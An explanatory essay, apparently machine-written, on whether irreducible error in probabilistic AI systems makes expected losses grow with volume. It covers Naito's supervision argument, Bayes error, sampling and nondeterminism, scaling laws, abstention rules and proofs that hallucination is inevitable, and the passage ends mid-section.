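# Irreducible error in probabilistic AI systems, and whether capability gains can offset the growth of expected loss

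## What is the argument that better AI cannot stop losses from growing?

Most current AI systems are probabilistic. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, uses patterns in its training data to estimate which words are likely to come next, and an image classifier estimates which label best fits a picture. Neither method guarantees a correct answer, so even a system that is nearly always right can be wrong in any particular case. Irreducible error is the part of a system's error that no improvement to the system would remove. It matters most in high-stakes uses, such as prescribing drugs, where a single mistake can cause serious or irreversible harm.

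Some authors argue that if a chance of error always remains, total harm must grow as people use the system more, and greater capability cannot stop that growth.

The reasoning starts from a short formula. The error probability, p, is the chance that one output or decision is wrong in a way that matters for its use. Volume, N, is the number of outputs or decisions in a given period, and severity, L, is the loss that one error causes when it takes effect. Multiplying them gives the expected loss, the average loss to anticipate over the period:

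expected loss = p × N × L

Suppose a company's AI system makes 10,000 decisions a year and gets 1% of them wrong, and each error costs $50,000. The company should expect 100 errors and a loss of $5 million a year. It then buys a better system that gets only 0.1% of decisions wrong and, because it is so good, gives it a million decisions a year.

| | p | N | Expected errors | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
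| Old system | 1% | 10,000 | 100 | $5 million |
| New system | 0.1% | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | $50 million |
| Accuracy needed to hold the loss steady | 0.01% | 1,000,000 | 100 | $5 million |

The expected loss rose tenfold even though the error rate fell tenfold, because the number of decisions rose a hundredfold. The expected loss stays constant only if p falls by the same factor by which N rises. The loss per decision did fall, from $500 to $50, and the formula leaves out both the value of the additional 990,000 decisions and the errors people would have made in them. Errors often come in clusters, but the formula still holds because averages add up whether or not the errors are independent. Clustering makes the worst year worse without changing the expected loss.

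### Naito's argument

*The Supervision Paradox* (Naito, 2026) turns this arithmetic into a general claim about AI and is the fullest statement of that claim. It is a preprint, posted in March 2026 with a notice that it has not been peer reviewed. Hiroki Naito is chief executive of UTIE Instruments, a Japanese company that sells advice on AI governance and funded the study. He declares that he did the research independently and promotes no product. We cannot judge whether the argument is sound from the lack of peer review or from Naito's commercial interest in the subject.

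His target is the "human in the loop", the arrangement in which a person reviews what an AI system produces and carries the final responsibility. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight for high-risk systems, and many company guidelines tell staff to verify everything at the end. Naito thinks this arrangement must fail as output grows. Put in order, his premises are these:

1. **Liability stays with humans.** No major jurisdiction treats an AI system as a legal person that can sign contracts or commit crimes, so a human being, or a company that humans control, answers for the damage. Naito writes this as R = 1 and treats it as a fixed condition.
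2. **Human checking capacity has a ceiling.** Attention and working memory are finite. Expertise varies from person to person, but in his view it does not change the order of magnitude. Nor do automated checking tools, since somebody has to verify what the tools produce.
3. **Output volume grows without limit.** Every fall in the cost of running a model opens up new work for it, and competition pushes firms to take that work. No steel supply or factory construction slows the process down. Naito writes V → ∞, where V is output per unit of time; over a fixed period it does the job of N.
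4. **The error probability never reaches zero, and it falls only asymptotically**, by smaller and smaller steps toward a limit. For the claim about zero he leans on a 2024 proof by Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli that language models cannot learn every computable function.
5. **Error probability and severity get worse as volume rises.** More output dulls the people who check it, and the errors they miss pile up until they do damage together.

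The last premise carries much of the weight, and it depends on what Naito means by p. Developers usually report how often a model is wrong on its own. He means the pass-through rate: the share of all outputs that are wrong and that the human reviewer also misses. Suppose a model errs in 1% of cases and its reviewer catches nine errors in ten. Then 0.1% of outputs are wrong and get through. A better model errs in only 0.2% of cases, but the reviewer has come to trust it and now catches half the errors, and 0.1% get through again. The fivefold improvement has bought nothing. (These numbers are only an illustration; Naito offers none.)

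A chemical plant operator can compare a temperature reading with a written safe range, but someone reviewing an AI-written legal memo has no such range and must rely on a personal sense of what sound reasoning looks like. Naito claims that reviewers get worse because long exposure to smooth, regular AI prose shifts this sense until a small factual distortion no longer feels odd. He thinks this happens even to attentive reviewers, which would make it a different problem from boredom or haste.

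Severity also grows because errors go unnoticed. An unnoticed error leads to no lawsuit and no new rule, so nothing prompts the organisation to slow down. Naito cites a clinical study by Asgari and colleagues (2025), which found a 1.47% rate of hallucinations (false or unsupported statements) and a 3.45% rate of omissions in notes that a language model had summarised. Rates like these look tolerable on any one day, until an error surfaces, perhaps in litigation over a contract, and investigators find the same mistake in every document that went through the same process. In Naito's model, the penalty stays close to zero until the hidden errors reach a critical quantity, and then it jumps.

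He concludes that p × N × L diverges, meaning that it eventually exceeds any bound. Liability and human capacity are fixed, so only volume can be controlled, and he proposes capping output at what people can check. He also concludes, more surprisingly, that as AI becomes more capable, its autonomous use in high-loss domains will shrink. He expects institutions to keep such systems from acting on their own in life-or-death medical judgments, national-security strategy, and the design of aircraft and nuclear reactors. He calls this an implication of the model rather than a forecast, although he also cites the AI Act's restrictions on high-risk uses as a sign that the contraction has begun.

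Naito considers the objection that doctors, judges and pilots also make fatal errors, so handing their work to an AI system that makes fewer should lower the expected loss. He gives three answers. Error rates from a standard test may not carry over to messy real cases. The arrival of AI also changes how well the humans around it perform, so the human error rate is not a stable baseline. And even if the machine were proven better, it would still be unclear who is liable. The first two answers are good reasons to distrust a particular comparison, but not to expect that AI would do worse in a fair one. The third concerns liability, which has no bearing on the size of the loss.

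### What the argument leaves out by design

Naito's claim is narrower than his title suggests. It covers only decisions where an error would cause a very large loss and no formal or mechanical procedure can establish that an output is correct. It excludes mathematical proof, the verification of programs against a specification, and closed physical simulation. In those fields a deterministic checker can reject the probabilistic generator's mistakes, and Naito accepts that this could bring the effective p close to zero. He also excludes everyday low-risk uses and fields where "statistical verification" can supply an outside standard.

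That last exclusion may be wider than he intends. Many medical decisions are hard to prove correct, but the patient's later course often shows whether the diagnosis was right, and a hospital that records these outcomes can estimate how often its system errs. It is unclear whether the theory covers such a hospital. Aircraft and reactor design are also difficult to classify, because he lists them among the fields that will exclude autonomous AI, yet both make heavy use of the physical simulation that he exempts.

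The argument is also conditional and static. It has the form "if these constraints hold together, these consequences follow", and it does not trace how volume or reviewers' skill would change over time. Naito has estimated none of the parameters, including how fast reviewers' skill deteriorates and how quickly institutions adapt, and the curves in his figures only illustrate the idea. Whether a product of changing quantities grows depends on how fast each of them changes, so a model without rates cannot settle whether losses diverge.

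### Who else holds part of the view

The premise that errors will always remain has much wider support than the conclusion about losses. Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr (2026) defend the premise in *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI*, an *AI and Ethics* article written mainly for military readers without technical training. They explain that machine learning fits a function to examples and then returns the most plausible output for a new input. That output may be false, and the system cannot reliably detect when it is. They write that being error-free "is not part of the methodology".

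One of the paper's hypothetical cases illustrates this kind of error. A system that ranks possible targets gives a high rank to a site because its pattern of activity matches hostile sites in earlier conflicts. But civilians began using the site for logistics after the training data were collected, so the recommendation is disastrous even though the site does match the old pattern. An officer who knows the area and how such systems work has a chance of catching the error.

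Stadelmann and colleagues therefore want informed people to take an active part in the decision. They recognize that human presence alone guarantees little. They read the research on automation as showing that review helps when operators can judge an output independently and have time to do so, but that under pressure it becomes rubber-stamping. They also grant that AI output routinely exceeds what humans can review, which is close to Naito's starting point, but they respond by proposing that people check selectively, concentrating on anomalies and irreversible decisions. They also propose "co-learning labs" in which teams train with a system until they know where it fails. They do not claim that total losses must grow.

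Carlos Gershenson, a complex systems researcher at Binghamton University, made a related argument about health care in a December 2025 article for The Conversation, which also appears on Naked Capitalism as *AI's Errors May Be Impossible to Eliminate*. He was responding to a bill in the US House of Representatives that would let AI systems prescribe drugs autonomously. Gershenson argues that the problem lies in the data. Respiratory and digestive illnesses can both cause fever, and patients with the same disease can show different symptoms, so the records of different conditions overlap and no algorithm can fully separate them.

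He had met the same difficulty in his own work, when he and his students used records of more than half a million people at Mexico's national university to predict who would finish a degree on time. The best algorithms reached about 80% accuracy. Many students were identical on every recorded feature, from grades to socioeconomic status, but some finished on time and others did not. Events after the first year, such as a pregnancy or a death in the family, could also change the outcome, and first-year records could not include them. No algorithm could reach 100% accuracy on those records, because students with identical records had different outcomes, but the limit may be higher than 80%.

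Gershenson concludes that it is too early for AI to prescribe without human oversight, and that human supervision may always be necessary where health is at stake. He expects doctors and machines together to do better than either alone. He, Stadelmann's group and Naito all expect errors to persist. Gershenson and Stadelmann's group propose human involvement as the remedy, but Naito believes it will fail as volume grows.

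### Three meanings of "irreducible"

Part of the argument's force comes from a word that can mean three different things.

The weakest meaning of "irreducible error" is that error is **never exactly zero**, which is all that Naito's fourth premise strictly means for p. A system that fails once in a trillion decisions satisfies this premise. The premise also doesn't limit improvement, since p can keep halving forever without reaching zero.

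A stronger meaning is that error has a **fixed positive floor**, a value below which p cannot fall on a given task, whatever the model. Gershenson's argument from overlapping data is for a floor of this kind, and the theory behind it is in a paper he co-wrote. *The Art of Misclassification* (Franco, Febres and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with a simple problem. Each item has one measured value x between 0 and 1, and belongs to class A with probability x and to class B with probability 1 − x. The best possible rule is to guess A whenever x is above one half, and B otherwise. This rule fails one time in ten at x = 0.9 and half the time at x = 0.5. If all values of x are equally common, it fails one time in four on average, so no classifier can do better than 75%, however large it is and however many such items it has seen. In the paper's own test, the large neural network did worse than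 the small one.

Such a floor depends on both the task and the measurements available. Gershenson's example is a model that knows only the age, weight and height of dogs and so confuses an Alaskan malamute with a Doberman. Adding a photograph should remove most of the overlap. The floor is also hard to estimate in practice. Franco and colleagues estimated the limit on accuracy for a range of real datasets, and ordinary classifiers exceeded the estimate on several of them. In one, a set of car evaluations, the features completely determine the answer, so there is no floor, yet the method put the limit well below the accuracy the models achieved.

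The remaining, practical meaning is that error stays **too high for the use in question**, which depends on how much error that use can tolerate. This is a separate question from whether error has a floor, because an error rate that is too high today can still have no floor, and any floor that does exist can be low enough to be acceptable.

Naito's premises about liability, human capacity and volume do not depend on any of these meanings, but his conclusions do. If p has a fixed positive floor, expected loss grows at least in proportion to volume and therefore diverges. If p is merely never exactly zero, expected loss may not diverge, because p may shrink fast enough to offset the growth of N. His phrase "falls only asymptotically" does not settle which case he means, since a curve can approach either zero or a positive value asymptotically. The decline of human reviewers cannot create a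 positive floor if the model's own error rate has none. A reviewer who catches nothing lets through all of the model's errors but adds none, so as long as reviewers do not spoil correct outputs, the pass-through rate cannot exceed the model's error rate and must go to zero if that rate does.

The prediction that use will shrink depends on the practical meaning. Institutions withdraw a system when the losses from its errors exceed the benefits of using it or what the law permits, and p × N × L does not include those benefits. Naito nearly concedes this when he says that some companies will accept a 0.1% chance of a ruinous incident for the efficiency they gain in the other 99.9% of cases.

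## Does chance make errors unavoidable?

People who expect AI errors to persist often say this is because AI systems are "probabilistic", which can mean three different things. A language model may choose its words by random sampling. Even if it doesn't, it uses probabilities estimated from a finite set of training examples. The outcome itself may also be uncertain, so that two cases with identical records turn out differently.

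Engineers can switch off the random draw, and better training can improve the estimates. Only uncertainty in the world puts a floor under the error probability, and even that floor drops when someone collects better information. (The theorems on hallucination are a separate matter.)

### How a language model chooses a word

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that are all positive and add up to one:

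probability of token i = exp(sᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ / T)

Here sᵢ is the score of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature, which the operator sets. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process with the longer text.

Suppose a model is completing the text "The capital of Australia is" and can choose from only three tokens. Its training data mentioned Sydney far more often than Canberra, so it gives Sydney a score of 4, Canberra 3 and Melbourne 2.

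| Setting | Sydney | Canberra (correct) | Melbourne |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| Temperature 1, top two tokens only | 73.1% | 26.9% | 0% |
| Temperature 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

A lower temperature exaggerates the differences between the scores. At a temperature of zero, the formula would divide by zero, so the software skips the draw and takes the token with the highest score, a method called greedy decoding. Truncated sampling discards the unlikely tokens before the draw. One version keeps a fixed number of tokens, and another keeps the smallest group whose probabilities reach a chosen total. With a total of 90%, the second version would keep Sydney and Canberra, whose probabilities add up to 91%.

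With plain sampling, some chance of a wrong word always remains, because softmax never gives any token a probability of exactly zero. Truncation and greedy decoding give most tokens a probability of exactly zero, so this argument doesn't apply to them.

But removing chance doesn't make the model right. At temperature 1 the imaginary model names the wrong city about three times in four, and at temperature 0 it does so every time. If Canberra had scored highest, temperature 0 would have removed the error. Across many such questions, temperature 0 replaces a chance of error on each with certain error on some and no error on the rest.

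### Why temperature zero still gives varying answers

Users of commercial models get varying answers to the same question even with greedy decoding, which should give the same answer every time. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab, traces the variation to rounding. Computers store a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. For example, if a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0 because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ before adding 0.1, it gets 0.1.

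The company's researchers found that results vary mainly because of how servers handle traffic. A server processes several users' requests together as a batch, and its software splits up the sums differently for batches of different sizes. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, so one user's result can change with the number of other people using the service. Many engineers had blamed graphics chips, which run many calculations side by side and may finish them in an unpredictable order. But when the researchers multiplied the same two matrices a thousand times on such a chip, the results were identical down to the last bit.

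These differences are tiny, but they matter when two tokens have nearly equal scores. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) gives an example in which greedy decoding picks "eggs" in one run and "butter" in another, so everything the model produces afterwards builds on a different word. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) tested greedy decoding on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size, and found that accuracy varied between them. Storing numbers with more digits reduced the variation considerably.

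Engineers can also remove the variation by making the software add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. According to a forum thread on *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, this produced a single answer across repeated runs but increased the time for one task from 26 seconds to 42. Reproducibility helps people find and study errors, but a reproducible model could still give the same wrong answer, such as "Sydney", every time.

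### A random method that almost never fails

The Miller–Rabin test, which cryptographic software uses to find large prime numbers, depends on random draws but is still extremely reliable. Each round uses a random number in a calculation that can show the candidate is composite, meaning that it is the product of two smaller numbers. A prime always passes. An odd composite number passes for at most a quarter of the possible draws, so its chance of passing k independent rounds is at most 4⁻ᵏ, which is less than one in a trillion for 20 rounds.

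Each additional round divides the bound on p, the error probability in the expected-loss formula, by four. The number of tests, N, could therefore quadruple with each added round without raising the bound on expected errors. The error probability never reaches zero, so error is irreducible in the weakest sense, but total losses need not grow.

Language models have no comparable guarantee. The Miller–Rabin bound holds for every composite number, and each round makes an independent pick. Repeated answers from one language model all come from the same learned scores. Taking the most common of many answers would therefore make the imaginary model more likely to answer "Sydney", though voting helps when the right answer is the most likely one.

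### Errors that come from learning

A model trained on a different set of examples would give somewhat different scores. Statisticians divide the resulting error into bias and variance. Both are defined over many models of the same kind, each trained on a fresh sample of data. Bias is the gap between the average of these models' predictions and the best possible prediction. Variance measures how widely the predictions scatter around their average.

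Suppose that patients with a certain medical record stay in hospital for either 8 or 12 days, equally often. The best prediction is 10 days. Three models, trained on different samples, predict 6, 7 and 8 days. The predictions average 7, so the bias is −3 and its square is 9. Their squared differences from that average are 1, 0 and 1, so the variance is about 0.67. Each patient's stay differs from the 10-day average by 2 days, which adds a noise term of 4.

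expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise = 9 + 0.67 + 4 = 13.67

A better-suited model reduces the bias and more data usually reduces the variance, but neither touches the 4. (The parts add up this neatly only for squared error. When answers are simply right or wrong, scatter can even help, as it does when random sampling produces an occasional "Canberra".)

Stadelmann and colleagues illustrate the trouble with finite data by fitting a curve to 11 slightly inaccurate points from a parabola. Where the points are close together, the curve follows the parabola well. In a wide gap between two points, a flexible curve could swing wildly, and the model would still return a prediction there with no sign that it was little better than a guess.

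They also give an example of a systematic error in a language model. In their question, a surgeon, "who is the boy's father", says that he cannot operate on his son. Asked who the surgeon is to the boy, a reasoning model answered that the surgeon was the boy's mother. The web contains many copies of an older riddle with this answer, so the wrong reply was the likely one given the training data. Drawing more answers from that model would not reliably correct the error, but training on suitable counterexamples might.

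Variance also explains why the large neural network did worse than the small one in the test by Franco and colleagues. A flexible model can fit the accidents of its training sample along with the real pattern. The unconstrained random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, likewise did worse than the constrained one. The researchers trained both networks without regularization, a standard safeguard against overfitting, so their result doesn't show that larger models do worse in general.

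### The error of the best possible predictor

The Bayes error is the counterpart, for yes-or-no questions, of the noise that remains after bias and variance are removed. It is the error rate of the best possible predictor given the inputs. For each possible input, this predictor uses the exact probability that each answer is correct and gives the more likely one.

An imaginary clinic has 1,000 patients, each with either a bacterial or a viral infection. The only input is a blood marker with three levels.

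| Blood marker | Bacterial | Viral | Best guess | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20 | 380 | Viral | 20 |
| Medium | 130 | 170 | Viral | 130 |
| High | 250 | 50 | Bacterial | 50 |
| All patients | 400 | 600 | | 200 |

The Bayes error is 200 in 1,000, or 20%. If these proportions hold for future patients, no algorithm that receives only the marker level can do better. Most of the errors come from the medium group, where the two infections overlap heavily.

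The lowest possible error rate, called the Bayes error, depends on how far apart the classes lie. *Classification at the Accuracy Limit* (2022) calculates how the ideal classifier's accuracy rises as the centres of two bell-shaped clouds of points move apart. For two equally common classes with a standard deviation of 1, the Bayes error is about 31% when the centres are 1 unit apart, 16% at 2 units and 2% at 4.

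The paper also shows that poor accuracy does not prove that classes overlap completely. Naive Bayes, a simple classifier, treats each measurement separately. It fails when the two clouds share a centre, because each measurement alone has the same distribution in both classes. A model that accounts for how the measurements vary together can still find a difference.

### Students with identical records

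Gershenson's graduation study is a real case of overlap. The students attended the university between 2008 and 2020, and finishing on time meant three, four or five years depending on the subject. The best accuracy was about 80%, and according to the article that Naked Capitalism reposted, even an algorithm his group had designed for the task did no better.

Comparing students with identical records also gives a way to calculate the minimum error. If ten students have the same record and seven of them finish on time, the best guess for that record is wrong for three. Adding up these errors across all sets of students with identical records would give the minimum for the records available. The article doesn't report that total.

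It also doesn't report how many students finished on time. If 75% of them had the same outcome, 80% accuracy would be only a small improvement on giving every student the same prediction. *Beyond Parents?* (2025), a study of who completes university, makes this comparison. In its test sample, 61.6% of students did not complete, so predicting that outcome for everyone would be right 61.6% of the time. Logistic regression, a simple statistical method, reached 69.3%, and a far more flexible neural network that used data on students' social connections reached 70.0%. The small difference suggests that a better algorithm would add little with those inputs. But the paper warns that its accuracy figures set no upper bound on what other data or models could achieve.

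Gershenson expects little help from data on more students, and suggests that each extra percentage point of accuracy might take 100 times as much data. More students would reduce variance, but distinguishing two students whose records match would require more facts about each of them.

His group's paper on "classifiability", which Franco and colleagues published in July 2025, proposes a way to estimate the limit from a dataset. It defines classifiability using entropy, a measure of uncertainty, but the version the researchers compute simplifies algebraically to an average. For each record, they take the most similar other records and find the share that belong to the most common class among them. The average of these shares is the estimated maximum accuracy.

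It is hard to decide how similar records must be to be grouped together. If the measurements are fine enough, no two records match exactly, so a very strict standard makes any finite dataset look perfectly predictable. A very loose standard treats the whole dataset as one group, and the estimate falls to the share of the largest class. The chosen measure of distance can also make a task look harder than it is. In a set of handwritten digits, according to the paper, it may place a 1 and a 7 closer together than they should be.

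### Why the floor moves

Suppose the clinic now gives an X-ray to the 300 patients in the medium group. Of the 135 with a positive result, 115 have a bacterial infection and 20 a viral one. Of the 165 with a negative result, 15 have a bacterial infection and 150 a viral one. The best guesses now produce 35 errors in this group instead of 130, and the Bayes error for the whole clinic falls from 20% to 10.5%. It falls because the input contains more information about the same patients, not because the algorithm has improved.

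Rearranging existing information does not lower the floor, because it tells the model nothing new about any individual point. It can still help a model get closer to the floor. Franco and colleagues, for example, describe two crescent-shaped classes that become easier to separate if the model uses angles and distances from a centre instead of ordinary coordinates.

The minimum error rate is fixed only where nobody can obtain the missing information before the decision. Franco and colleagues give the example of a truly random coin toss, which no model can predict more accurately than the coin's bias allows. Many practical cases fall between fixed and avoidable error. A university that waited until students' third year to predict graduation could use later events to make more accurate predictions, but it would have less time to help the students at risk.

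A fixed floor on the error rate would support Naito's claim that losses grow with volume, but a human who sees only the same inputs faces the same floor. A doctor may do better by talking to the patient, but the improvement again comes from more information, and a system that receives the doctor's notes could use some of that information too.

A floor on the number of errors also doesn't set a proportional floor on the loss, because some errors do more harm than others. Suppose that missing a bacterial infection does ten times as much harm as treating a viral one needlessly. With the blood marker alone, the most accurate rule misses 150 bacterial infections and treats 50 viral ones, which adds up to 1,550 units of harm. Treating the medium group as well raises the errors from 200 to 240 but cuts the harm to 420 units.

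### The constant term in scaling laws

Language models seem to have an irreducible error of their own, because it appears as a constant in the formulas that researchers use to predict their performance. The best-known example comes from Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and fitted this formula:

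prediction loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / P^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

P is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network, and D is the number of tokens in the training data. Prediction loss measures how poorly a model predicts the next token of existing text. It is the average of the negative logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually came next. This loss is separate from the expected loss from errors. Chinchilla, which the researchers built using these results, had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. With these values, the last two terms add up to about 0.25, so the predicted loss is about 1.94.

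As P and D grow, those two terms shrink toward zero and 1.69 remains. This value corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among five or six equally likely tokens each time. It is an extrapolation from models of that period rather than an observed result, and it applies to the mixture of text they were trained on.

Much of the remaining uncertainty comes from people phrasing the same thing in different ways. Suppose that half of all correct replies to "What is the capital of France?" begin with "Paris" and half with "The". A perfect model gives each a probability of one half, so its prediction loss on the first token is 0.69. It can answer correctly every time even though it cannot reduce this loss.

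A model can also have a low prediction loss and still make a serious error. Suppose that in a 1,000-token medical summary, the model assigns a probability of 60% to the wrong digit of a drug dose and 40% to the right one. This adds less than 0.001 to the average loss, but greedy decoding outputs the wrong dose every time. So the constant 1.69 does not imply a minimum rate of wrong answers. Part of the constant reflects facts that no reader could infer, such as the result of a coin toss, and a model that has to answer a question about such a fact has a nonzero Bayes error.

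### Declining to answer

Even when the inputs set a floor, a system does not have to answer every case. Abstention means declining to answer, or passing the case to someone else, when confidence is too low. It lowers the error rate among the answers given, at the price of coverage, the share of cases that the system answers. With the blood marker alone, the clinic has these options:

| Groups the system answers | Coverage | Errors | Error rate among answers |
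|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 200 | 20% |
| Low and high | 70% | 70 | 10% |
| Low only | 40% | 20 | 5% |

C. K. Chow set out the standard rule in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). The system should answer when q × L is less than c, and otherwise abstain and hand the case over. Here q is the probability that its best guess is wrong in this case, L is the loss from an error, and c is the loss from handing the case over, including from any mistakes the next person makes.

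In the clinic, q is 5% for the low group, 17% for the high group and 43% for the medium group. If an error costs $1,000 and a handover costs $200, the system should answer whenever q is below 20%, so it hands over only the medium group. The total cost is $130,000 (70 errors and 300 handovers), compared with $200,000 if it answers everyone. With the X-ray, q is below 20% in every group, so the system can answer everyone.

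If an error costs $10,000 and a handover still costs $200, the limit falls to 2% and the system should hand over every case. This gives some support to Naito's expectation that institutions will keep AI from acting alone where losses are very high. But the limit applies to q, which better models and inputs can reduce, so a system that must abstain today may be able to answer later.

The rule also needs trustworthy values of q. For the medium group, these come from how often each of the two infections occurred in past patients. The rule works badly for confident mistakes such as "Sydney", to which the model gives a probability of 66.5%, and for unfamiliar cases such as the gap in Stadelmann's curve. Stadelmann and colleagues list methods for estimating uncertainty, including comparing the predictions of several models, but note that these often need a lot of computing power and that models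 can still fail confidently in unexpected ways.

The cases that the system declines still need a decision. If it passes 30% of patients to doctors and the number of patients rises tenfold, the doctors receive ten times as many cases.

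## What do the proofs that hallucination is inevitable show?

Several papers prove that language models must hallucinate, using two kinds of proof. Proofs from computability theory, the study of what programs can compute, show that every model fails on some inputs, but not how often users will send it those inputs. Statistical proofs quantify the error rate, but only for models that meet certain conditions, most of which developers can change.

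### The diagonal argument

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) treats a trained language model as a computable function, meaning a program that accepts any string of text, always finishes, and always gives the same output for the same input. A task is also a function, with exactly one correct output for every input. A model hallucinates on a task if, at every stage of its training, it gets at least one input wrong. This definition is much broader than the usual one, since it includes arithmetic mistakes and even correct answers worded differently from the expected output.

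The proof uses diagonalization, which Georg Cantor used in the nineteenth century to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. It sets up a table with a row for each model and a column for each possible input, in this case a question with a whole-number answer.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **4** | 7 | 2 |
| Model 2 | 4 | **9** | 2 |
| Model 3 | 5 | 7 | **0** |
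| Correct answer | 5 | 10 | 1 |

The proof then uses the table to define a task. The correct answer to question 1 is one more than model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 is one more than model 2's answer, and so on down the diagonal. Every model on the list therefore gets at least one question wrong, however long the list is. More training doesn't help, because each stage of a model's training has its own row.

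A small change gives every model infinitely many errors. The correct answer to question n is now one more than the largest answer that models 1 through n give to it. The answer to question 3 becomes 3, because the first three models answered 2, 2 and 0. Model 1 then gets every question wrong, and model 1,000 gets every question wrong from question 1,000 onward.

The list can include every language model now in use. Xu and colleagues add that their formal world is part of the real one, and conclude that hallucination must be inevitable in the real world too. This last step is weak, because the theorem shows only that for any such list of models, there is some task at which they all fail. It doesn't show that summarising a contract or reading an X-ray is a task of that kind. The correct answers in the proof are computable, so a slower program that isn't on the list could get all of them right.

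### Infinitely many errors with almost no probability

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept and strengthen the theorem. They construct a single task on which every possible program fails infinitely often, though no computer could work out the right answers to that task. They then consider how likely a user is to encounter a failure.

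Suppose users ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, and question i with probability (1/2)ⁱ. A model that answers only the first 20 correctly fails on infinitely many questions, but the chance that a user asks one of them is (1/2)²⁰, or about one in a million. If the model learns to answer the next ten, it still fails on infinitely many, but the chance falls to about one in a billion. The volume N could then grow a thousandfold without raising the expected number of errors.

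The general result covers any task and any fixed distribution of inputs. Enough training data will almost certainly bring the error probability below any target above zero, provided that the training questions come from the same distribution as users' questions and the training answers are all acceptable. This holds even if engineers don't know roughly how long the inputs tend to be, but they need that information to calculate in advance how much data is enough.

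The proof relies on a deliberately crude program that memorises its training examples and returns a blank for anything else. Very long inputs are rare and there are only finitely many short ones, so a big enough training sample will contain nearly all the inputs users are likely to send.

The training set required by the proof can be extremely large. If an alphabet has 27 characters and 99.5% of questions are at most ten characters long, the proof's formula requires about 45 quintillion examples for 99% confidence that the error probability is below 1%. Suzuki and colleagues show that no method can avoid this rapid growth in the worst case. They don't think real models need so much data, because real language has patterns that a model can learn.

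So the error probability p can fall as low as anyone likes, but the proof doesn't show that it falls quickly. In the example above, each newly learned question halves p. If question i instead had probability 1/(i × (i + 1)) of being asked, a model that knew the first m questions would err with probability 1/(m + 1). The model would have to know about a thousand times as many questions to cut p a thousandfold.

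### What the theorem does for Naito's argument

Naito's premise that p never reaches zero rests on the 2024 theorem, which doesn't quite establish it. His p concerns only the decisions people actually give the system, and the failures the theorem guarantees may include none of those. Even if they include some, error is "irreducible" only in the weakest sense, and Suzuki's result shows why that doesn't imply growing losses.

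Both papers treat language models as deterministic functions, so the theorem doesn't derive error from randomness either. The diagonal argument would apply equally well to a program with no probabilities in it. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their work offers little insight from a probabilistic perspective.

Their examples of problems that cause hallucination also fit Naito's theory badly. Most are problems in logic and arithmetic, such as deciding whether any combination of true and false values satisfies a formula. Naito's theory leaves out fields where a formal procedure can check the answer, and logic and arithmetic are among the clearest examples of such fields.

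Xu and colleagues conclude that language models cannot make safety-critical decisions automatically without external aids such as knowledge bases or human control. They call this a direct corollary of their theorem, but it doesn't follow, because a system's safety depends on how often it errs in real cases, which the theorem doesn't establish. They also say the theorem doesn't apply to a model that gets extra information about the task from a database or another tool, as many commercial systems now do.

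### Facts that appear only once

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) look for a minimum rate of hallucination. Their proof combines calibration and missing mass.

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she gives a 30% chance of rain. Kalai and Vempala apply the same idea to the statements in a text. In their sense, a model is calibrated if the statements it would generate with a given probability have that same probability, on average, in real text.

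Missing mass is the chance that the next fact from the source of the training data is missing from that data. Nobody can observe it directly, but a method that goes back to Alan Turing estimates it from the facts that appear exactly once. If you removed one document at random from the training data, the remaining documents would lack its fact only if that fact had appeared once. The share of documents whose fact appears only once is therefore a good estimate of how often a new document will contain a new fact.

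One of the paper's examples is a sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday at a particular restaurant. Suppose the training data consist of a million posts about lunches, and half of them describe a lunch that no other post mentions. The estimated missing mass is then 50%, so about half of a calibrated model's lunch statements must describe lunches that are not in the training data. The model can't distinguish which of these happened, and false combinations of person, food, place and day vastly outnumber true ones. Nearly all the new lunches will be false, so about half of the model's lunch statements will be hallucinations.

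hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − small corrections

One correction accounts for sampling error and is less than one percentage point with a million posts. Another depends on the ratio of true statements to false ones, which is tiny for statements about lunches.

The setting is easier for the model than real life because the training data contain no falsehoods and the world doesn't change. The model also gets no prompt, so the 50% refers to text it generates freely, not to its answers to users. The most important assumption is that all unseen statements are about equally likely to be true, although a looser version of the result allows some variation.

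This assumption fails for facts that follow a rule. A model can learn to compare numbers, so there is no statistical reason for it to get "572 < 120,523" wrong, even if it has never seen that statement. The bound doesn't explain invented references either, because a published article usually appears in many places, including its authors' CVs. Kalai and Vempala say that their result does not make hallucination inevitable. Developers can reduce the hallucination rate with further training, but this makes the model less calibrated.

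### Judging statements and generating them

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to cover prompts, "I don't know" answers and other kinds of error. The paper compares generating a statement with the simpler task of judging whether a given statement is valid. It imagines testing this judgment on a set of statements, half of them real and half random false ones.

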